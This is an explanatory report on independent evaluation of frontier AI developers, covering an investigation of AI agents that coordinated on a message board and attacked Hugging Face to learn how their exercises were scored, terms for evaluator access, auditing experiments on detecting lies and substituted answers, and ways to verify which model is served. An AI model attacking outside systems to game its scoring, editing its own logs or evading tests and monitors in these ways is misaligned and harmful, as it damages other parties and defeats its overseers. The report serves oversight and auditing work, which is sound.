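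Anthropic imposed a heavier limit on publication a few months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had extensive access and could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Greater access may make this problem more common, because the most informative evidence inside a company is often the most confidential.

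### Whether the OpenAI investigation was independent

Critics thought the terms gave OpenAI too much control. Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all, but objected that a company with so much at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Some readers of the report went further, arguing that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can redact it and the authors need that company's goodwill to investigate the next incident.

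The investigators described OpenAI as very forthcoming. Nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth during an unusually busy period. OpenAI invited them back twice, supplied much more data than it had at first, and let them run its models at ten times the original rate. The investigators concluded that the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for investigations of this kind.

The record supports both accounts. OpenAI's cooperation made the report far better than it would have been after two days, and the critics cite no finding that OpenAI suppressed. But OpenAI could have stopped cooperating at any point. On 3 August it was prepared to go ahead with the narrower data, and it supplied the fuller set only after the investigators had measured how much was missing and said so in their draft. Because they were free to publish this, OpenAI probably had a reason to supply the missing data.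 An evaluator with no legal powers can get the same leverage by securing the right to describe what it did not see.

Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed with the critics on the larger issue, writing that people should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily, according to Jackson and Ford. California's SB 53 does require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues point out that this breach fell outside the law's narrow definition, which centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

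### Which conclusions stand

The investigation corrected at least one widespread belief. Until August, most outside accounts held that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercises. The investigators found that most of them wanted to learn how the exercises were scored, and Platformer's columnist acknowledged having repeated the earlier version. The terms of the investigation affect some conclusions much more than others:

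| Conclusion a reader might draw | Does the investigation support it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | Yes, as estimates | The final data covered most of the activity |
| Most attackers wanted to learn about the scoring | Probably | The agents wrote down their reasons, but AI analysts selected and summarised much of the evidence |
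| An agent first gained administrator access on 26 June | Not checked | Only OpenAI's statement supports the date |
| The incident was a one-off | No | Wider patterns were out of scope, and OpenAI has described similar message boards since May |
| The main model would have stopped short of anything worse | No | The question was out of scope, and the investigators could not run the model |
| The agents did no lasting harm inside OpenAI | No | Events after 13 July were out of scope |
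| OpenAI's fixes will prevent a repeat | No | The fixes were out of scope |

The last four conclusions could still be true, but they need evidence from another source. One such source is Hugging Face's own account of the attack, because OpenAI did not control the records behind it. That account can help establish what happened on Hugging Face's systems, but not inside OpenAI.

### What has changed since

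Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit, so audits like HireVue's are no longer voluntary everywhere. For the most advanced models, the main change has been in evaluators' access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving METR "employee-like access" in October 2026. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers weaker than what Altman had promised.

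An evaluator who is already inside a company when something goes wrong should lose less time and depend less on staff to select the records. However, the companies still offer this access voluntarily. Altman has told reporters that independent auditing at the federal level "makes a lot of sense". Until a law requires it, a developer can set the questions and dates for the next investigation, as OpenAI did in July.

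## Agreeing on access before the work starts

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied fuller data only after the outsiders had shown how much was missing. An evaluator can bargain more easily before signing, when the developer still wants a credible outside name on the assessment and the evaluator loses little by declining. Two months later, the evaluator has announced the project and turned down other work, so it would lose far more by walking away.

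### What to settle in advance

First, the agreement should let the evaluator see every checkpoint of Heron, including models the company uses only internally, and choose which to test, so that the developer cannot pick a flattering one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Keeping old versions available uses some of the developer's computing capacity, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, it lets other people repeat the tests on the same model after a newer one has replaced it.

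The evaluator should ask for the chain of thought as the model wrote it. A summary of Heron's reasoning might leave out the line where Heron guesses that it is being tested, and that line may be the best clue that the result is misleading. Developers guard this text because a competitor could train its own models on it.

Some questions require access to the model's internals, which include its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). With activations, an evaluator has a better chance of noticing that the developer has passed off a doctored answer as the model's own. But the internals are among the most valuable things a developer owns. A common compromise is an interface that lets the evaluator run certain analyses while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

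For training and monitoring records, the most important thing to agree on is who selects them. If the evaluator can search all of the records and draw its own sample, the developer has much less control over what the evaluator reads. Setting up this access takes staff time, and some records contain customers' private data, which the developer may have to remove first.

The evaluator should also choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager present. Otherwise Heron's developer can keep the evaluator from interviewing the engineer who advised against release. Interviews take employees away from their work, and employees may say things the company hasn't checked, so developers often want separate rules on how evaluators use interviews.

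Computing capacity is easy to overlook in a contract. Suppose the evaluator plans 200 tasks, with five attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt, or 10 billion tokens in all. If the developer limits it to 500 million tokens a day, the tests take 20 days. With 100 million tokens per attempt, they would take 200 days. An evaluator who discovers this limit after starting will have to cut the token budget, which makes Heron look less capable than it is. To offer a generous limit, the developer must give up capacity that it could have sold or used for research.

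The assessment period should start when the evaluator's software works with the model, not when the parties sign the agreement. Longer assessments occupy the developer's staff and can delay a release. One way to avoid the delay is to stop tying assessments to releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies in an exercise that METR designed to repeat periodically. Agreeing to a fixed schedule also prevents a developer from timing an assessment to make itself look good.

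No list of terms will cover everything, so the evaluator needs some right to follow new leads. If it is testing whether Heron deletes files and finds that Heron also edits its own logs, a narrow contract may stop it from investigating the edits. The developer objects that it cannot predict how much work an open-ended right will cause. A reasonable compromise is to reserve part of the evaluation time, perhaps a fifth, for questions that neither side foresaw.

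Finally, the agreement should cover what happens if the developer withdraws. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes the early findings can end the project and leave no public record of it, as in the unannounced assessment described earlier. The contract could set a minimum period, require written reasons for ending early, and let the evaluator publish the fact that the work stopped. A contract can rarely force a company to keep cooperating, but these terms would prevent it from leaving quietly and could make withdrawal expensive or embarrassing.

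### Access levels and assurance levels

An evaluator may not need all of this for every model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
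| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals as well, such as the probabilities of each word or some activations | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box: all internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define the term. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels of access correspond to these in order, though they expect the correspondence to shift as practice changes.

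More access can correct errors in both directions. An evaluator with access to a model's internals may find an ability that prompting did not reveal, and one with more time and background information may discover that an alarming score came from a faulty test. But these levels describe only the kind of access an evaluator receives. A developer could grant AL3 access to the wrong checkpoint, and the evaluator would then be studying a model that nobody uses.

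*Frontier AI Auditing*, the survey by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can provide. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

At the bottom of that scale, an auditor has to take a lot on trust because it sees the system for only a few weeks, on dates the developer knew in advance, and mostly through material the developer prepared. If it finds no problems, it cannot tell whether any exist. Each higher level has to replace some of the developer's claims with evidence the developer cannot easily shape. Non-public records and interviews help, since a false account then has to agree with many documents and many people. Samples the auditor draws itself help more. To come close to ruling out deception, the auditor would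 also need an independent way to confirm which model is running, and would have to stay long enough that the developer couldn't behave well for a month and then return to its usual practices.

A week of white-box access therefore provides little protection against a dishonest developer, while a permanent presence without access to the internals could provide quite a lot. An evaluator should ask for a level of each kind in the contract and report both to readers.

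### What access buys, compared with data and computing power

Developers resist some requests more than others, so it helps to know which ones an evaluator can give up. In the experiments mentioned earlier, which used small neural networks as auditors, Goyal and colleagues varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, which stood in for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times for each of three tasks.

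Two of the three tasks were mentioned earlier: estimating the fairness gap between two groups of people, and spotting an answer that the developer had taken from a different input. In the third, the auditor judged whether a language model's reply was a lie. The fairness task is scored by average error, so lower is better. The other two are scored by the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer or lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

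| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of auditor, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | One hidden layer adds 0.13 on average; each further layer adds 0.01 or less |
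| Effect of more data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger auditors | Helps up to about 100 queries | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger auditor | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, beyond the smallest sizes | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

Access beyond the model's answers matters little for measuring the fairness gap, because the gap is the difference between two averages of those answers. The auditor mainly needs enough answers to estimate it well.

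The results were different for manipulated answers. The classifiers took in five numbers and answered yes or no. To fake an answer, the simulated developer found the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and reported the model's response to that input instead. An auditor who saw only the yes or no scored 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it made, because the answer alone doesn't show which input produced it. The score rose by 0.08 when the auditor could see the model's raw numerical output, and by 0.06 with the last hidden layer, the internal layer nearest the answer. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose.

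A developer could play a similar trick with Heron by receiving the evaluator's question about nerve agents, quietly sending Heron a question about pesticides, and returning that answer. The experiment suggests that internals would help an evaluator notice, but 0.69 is far from reliable detection. The auditor had also trained on labelled examples of the same trick from about 1,050 other models, which real evaluators don't have. A developer that can swap an answer can also try to fake the internals. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder, but catching it would take a more capable auditor and checks for consistency across many samples.

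For lies, most of the benefit came from a single hidden layer. An auditor with 100 transcripts and the layer nearest the answer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the auditor scored 0.98. The benefit varied between models. From the reply text alone, the auditor scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. A standard that sets one level of access for every model will therefore require too much access from some developers and too little from others.

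These lies were also artificial, because they came from models instructed to deceive. When the auditors were tested on kinds of lie they had not trained on, their average score with full access and the most training data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model deliberately picks a different answer when the user's purpose seems harmful, the score fell to about chance. More training data usually made this worse, perhaps because the auditors had learned the quirks of one kind of lie.

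Two of the three tasks used invented data and classifiers with only three small hidden layers, so the exact figures should not go into a contract. The main charts also show the best of the 64 runs at each setting, which overstates the auditors' performance for the reason explained earlier, though it affects comparisons between settings less. The broad pattern is still useful in a negotiation. An evaluator who wants to know whether Heron treats two groups of applicants differently can give up access to the internals in exchange for more queries, but one who doubts that the answers really come from Heron should not accept that trade.

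### What the Forum asks for and what developers now grant

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

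Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the developer, keep editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
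- Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- The developer cannot retaliate over unflattering findings, for instance through lawsuits, and funding continues even when findings are unwelcome.
- Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

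Some signatories run organisations that would do the evaluating, so they have an interest in good terms. The last condition is still a useful benchmark because an evaluator can check it, by asking which systems the company's own risk assessors use and comparing them with the systems it can use itself. AEF-1, an existing standard for external evaluations, is looser because it requires "sufficient technical access" for the question under study, and the two sides can disagree about what is sufficient.

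Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the Forum's benchmark. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that they have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

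According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That is about 27 weeks of one person's work. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and use of AI. By comparison, the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the equivalent of 18 days on OpenAI's premises.

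OpenAI's four agreements, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each cover a particular subject:

| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals; the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
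| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors is under discussion | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |

Within the chosen reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model earns rewards for successful attempts, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has less freedom. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.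 It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

So far OpenAI has not provided the employee-level access that Altman promised. In its announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access".

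OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, which also signed the Accord, says companies pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's agreements plausibly meet that wording, as Mowshowitz accepts. But he objects that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, an omission that looks to him like a retreat. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

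One argument for OpenAI's approach is that four teams with defined subjects may finish something useful sooner than a team with unrestricted access and no clear question. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, which it and Transluce intend to follow with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz himself welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI acted without being legally required to. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose role looks to him like contract work.

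The scoped terms leave OpenAI with more of the choices that allow selective disclosure. Transluce will judge a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests. If it finds them good, readers will learn little about the other tests, which might be the weak ones. OpenAI could reduce this problem without granting employee-level access by giving Transluce a list of every alignment test and letting it pick. METR's agreement already works partly this way, because METR decides where to look within OpenAI's largest run. But a problem could have arisen in another run.

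### Dependence on the developer

Gyges argues that METR cannot act as a real check on Anthropic, even with the access Amodei promised. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for accountants would disqualify METR. He adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic's ability to revoke that authority weakens the comparison with banking most, because a bank cannot remove its regulator's supervisors.

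Money is less of a worry in METR's case. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it used free tokens, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. If it offended a developer, it would probably lose access before it lost income. But its work depends on access, and the Hugging Face investigators admitted that such considerations had affected some of their judgment calls.

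Embedding may make this worse. People who share an office for months make friends and come to see some of the company's problems as its staff do, but they also learn things that a visitor would miss. The Forum's answer is to embed several organisations, so that one evaluator's findings might reveal another's blind spots. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which at least address the risk that an evaluator hopes for a job at the company.

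As larger firms enter the field, it also becomes harder to decide which evaluators count as independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture has far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator, which would help with the shortage that Gyges describes. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and the Forum's letter rules out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

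None of these measures lets an evaluator keep its access when the developer wants to end it, and only a law could do that. Until there is one, terms on withdrawal can at least ensure that readers find out when a developer has ended access.

### The risk to secrets

The other common objection is that embedded evaluators will leak what they see. Copying files is the easier part to prevent. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to each person's role, on-site reading rooms and logs of which files people open. Company laptops and on-site work, which both Anthropic and OpenAI use, serve the same purpose. These measures also let the developer see what the evaluator is reading, so the contract should say who can look at the logs.

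What people remember is harder to control. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator who has learned why one company's training run failed will still know it when working with the other. METR could assign a separate team to each company, but evaluators would then lose the comparisons between companies that make their experience valuable. A cooling-off period between assignments would lower the risk but leave scarce experts idle.

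The risk that information will reach competitors is a reason to share some details, such as the design of a training method, only with the few evaluators who need them to answer their question. It is a weak reason to withhold incident records or test results, because a competitor would learn much less from those.

### From access to evidence

An evaluator can have access to every system and still lack the evidence to support a conclusion, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

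In its autumn assessment, METR concluded after eleven weeks that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. In this case the gap may have been fairly small, since both sides were uncertain.

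Apollo Research proposes to organise the work around specific claims by the developer, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. One claim it will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To test such a claim about Heron, the evaluator would first write down what counts as an attempt, so that nobody can change the definition after seeing the transcripts. It would then decide how many transcripts to read.

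Suppose the store holds a million transcripts and the evaluator reads 3,000 of them, drawn at random, without finding an attempt. If one transcript in 1,000 contained an attempt, the chance of missing them all would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, provided it would recognise an attempt, but the store could still contain up to 1,000 of them. If the developer's staff had picked the 3,000 transcripts, the evaluator could not infer any limit on the true rate from finding no attempts. The right to draw the sample therefore matters more to the evaluator than access to more transcripts.

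## Confirming that the model tested is the model in use

An evaluator that draws its own sample of Heron's answers still has to confirm that Heron produced them. Most evaluators send prompts to a server and receive text. Each request names a model, but the developer's software determines which weights that name refers to, what hidden instructions are added and which filters are applied. Customers, or the developer's own staff, may be using a different setup. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, for example, voted on a customised version of Maverick that differed from the one Meta released.

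Evaluators cannot reliably confirm which model they are testing by asking it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models to identify themselves. The models named their family and developer but could not reliably give their size, and they usually gave the wrong name when a hidden instruction told them to claim to be Meta's Llama.

### Comparing the outputs of two endpoints

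The cheapest method is to check whether two *endpoints*, the addresses to which programs send requests, give answers with the same statistical pattern. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts from each endpoint, then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which the text matched. If both endpoints run the same model, two answers from different endpoints should match about as often as two from the same endpoint. To see whether a lower match rate between endpoints could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups many times, and measure the gaps that arise.

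At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models, such as ones that a provider had compressed to save money. It detected 75% of complete swaps between closely related models, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, and all other complete swaps. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

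A provider that expects a test can defeat it. When Cai and colleagues took one answer in five from a compressed substitute, the test raised an alarm no more often than it would have if every answer had come from the real model. A provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper and more accurate test, which asks models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Each model tends to pick certain options more often than others, so the pattern of picks works as a fingerprint. An audit took 250 requests and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For each of the four models studied most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

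This test also detects changes in settings. When the researchers told a DeepSeek model to answer in lower case or in a particular format, the test flagged it in at least 99% of audits, although the weights had not changed. An alarm therefore shows only that something differs, and the evaluator has to find out what changed.

Miao and colleagues studied resellers, whose answers they could compare with those of the developer's official service. An evaluator that doubts the developer has no such reference, but it can make one by recording a fingerprint from the endpoint it tests. After release, it would send the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts that the developer does not know about. For a model used internally, an embedded evaluator could send the prompts from a staff account.

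An evaluator that can run the weights itself, for instance on the developer's premises, can do a stronger test by comparing the probabilities that its own copy and the endpoint assign to each word. Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities can reveal compression or a small version change, although differences in hardware and software also shift them slightly. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare overall patterns of answers from tests in which both sides share the random seed used to generate an answer. With the seed, the evaluator can regenerate a particular answer and check whether it matches.

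### Committing to the weights in advance

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. Before testing starts, Heron's developer would hash the file of weights and give the result to the evaluator, who publishes it with the date. After release, someone the evaluator trusts hashes the weights on the servers that customers use. If the two hashes match, the files are identical. The developer does not have to show anyone the weights, and hashing a terabyte of them at one gigabyte a second takes only about 17 minutes.

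The commitment stops the developer from quietly replacing the file after seeing the results, but it does not show that the file produced the answers. The developer could hash Heron and connect the evaluator to another model, unless the evaluator watches staff load the file or uses one of the methods below.

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Developers often run compressed copies of a model, and a compressed copy has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically. The developer should therefore commit to every version it plans to run and show how it made each one from the original.

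*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to connect a commitment to an answer that takes little computation. The server commits to all the intermediate numbers it computed, then reveals a randomly chosen path through them, along with the weights on that path, so the client can check the arithmetic. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the server committed to its work in about 6 milliseconds, and the client checked the path in about 12. This spot check can miss a discrepancy elsewhere in the calculation, and each check reveals a few of the weights.

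### Hardware attestation

With *hardware attestation*, the evaluator relies on a processor's signed report of which program it has loaded. Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, a sealed area whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an evaluation around one:

1. The enclave starts a program that both sides have inspected. The processor hashes the program and its own firmware, and signs the hashes with a key that cannot leave the chip.
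2. The developer and the evaluator check the signature, and check that the hashes match the program they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the test code and questions, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave hashes what it received, runs the tests and releases a single overall result.
5. The processor signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to that result, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

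The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer cannot train Heron on the questions because it never sees them. After release, an enclave can attach a similar statement to each answer a customer receives, showing that the answer came from the model with that score.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor (GPU). Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of unprotected processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave itself multiplied the cost by 2.2. The lack of a GPU accounts for most of the 48-fold difference between the enclave and the GPU, since unprotected cores already cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU (the figure given in the paper's introduction). The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the full model on the GPU, so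 the signed score was genuine but understated what the full model could do.

Newer hardware removes most of this slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own protected mode. Protection reduced the model's output by about 15% when it handled one request at a time and by less than 3% when it handled 64. But the largest models need many GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protection did not yet extend across multiple GPUs.

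Everyone involved has to trust the manufacturer of the processor. Researchers have published several attacks on secure processors, and according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the H100 protects against. This matters because the developer being evaluated may have physical control of the machine. An attacker who broke the protection could read the test questions or the weights, and one who obtained the signing key could issue a valid report for a model that never ran.

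An evaluator can reduce this risk by running the tests in a data centre that the developer does not control. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running them on processors from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which report to trust. However, a flaw in any one of the processors could then leak the model's weights and the test questions.

Companies have so far developed attestation mainly to protect their own secrets and their customers' data. In a design Anthropic published in 2025, a central server releases decryption keys only to machines that run approved software. Anthropic approves the software, but said it was exploring arrangements in which other parties check the software and run their own key servers. An evaluator that did both could withhold the key from any machine whose software it had not approved. According to noze, the best evidence a company can currently show an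 auditor about a system in production is a log, and Amazon's Bedrock service keeps one only if the customer turns it on.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to show that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score. The developer first commits to the weights. Software then breaks the model's work into simple arithmetic steps and produces a proof that each step followed correctly from the committed weights and the prompt. The evaluator checks the proof using random challenges, which a false proof would almost certainly fail. After checking the answers to every question in a test, the evaluator can calculate the score itself. Unlike attestation, this method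 does not require trust in a chip manufacturer.

The commitment has to be in a form that suits the proofs, and producing it takes longer than computing an ordinary hash. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), this took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model, with 13 billion. The developer has to do this only once per model.

Producing the proofs has been the main obstacle, but the systems improved greatly in 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles Meta's 401-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented a rival system and compared the two with zkLLM, an earlier one:

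| System | Largest model, in parameters | Proving speed on one GPU | Size of a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | About 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | Yes |

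Generating a proof still takes much more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that price, proving all 10 billion tokens in the Heron evaluation planned earlier would cost about $156,000 and take one GPU seven years. Heron would probably also be much larger than Sable's models.

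The evaluator can collect all the answers first and then demand proofs for only a random 300. The developer has to be able to prove any answer it gave, so it cannot safely take many from another model. If it had taken 1% of them from another model, the chance that all 300 were genuine would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At Sable's price, proofs for 300 answers of 4,096 tokens would cost about $19.

What a proof covers depends on the system. By default, FlashProve proves only the one token that follows a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Solberg points out that this setting does not check the random choices a model makes when it varies its answers, and that it still passes a reply that someone has cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, including those random choices and where the reply ends. But its proofs leak information, and about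 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but limits how many batches of proofs one commitment can support. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without that limit.

Both systems also prove the behaviour of a modified model. Ordinary models use decimal arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. FlashProve and Sable replace it with whole-number arithmetic, which always gives the same result. Sable's version of one 32-billion-parameter model gave a different most likely next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, and scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. The difference in scores is small, but the proof applies to the model Heron's customers use only if the developer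 gives them the whole-number version.

### Matching tools, settings and safeguards

Even with proof that the weights are identical, Heron may perform differently in the evaluation than in use. In its 2026 guidance on external evaluations, OpenAI gives the example of compaction, a harness feature that preserves the important parts of a long task as its record grows. GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks with compaction than without it. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model despite testing the right one. Budgets also affect performance, as the UK cyberattack exercise showed.

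How closely the settings must match depends on what is being tested. An evaluator testing Heron's safeguards needs the same filters and hidden instructions that customers get. An evaluator testing Heron's capabilities should give it at least the tools and budget that a capable user would, so the setup can be more generous than the product's but not poorer. OpenAI asks evaluators testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, the coding tool that many of its customers use.

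OpenAI recommends that reports state the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards, and limits on tokens, attempts and time. Heron's developer could put these details in a file and hash it together with the weights. Anyone with access to the live system could later check whether the file had changed, but not whether the system followed it.

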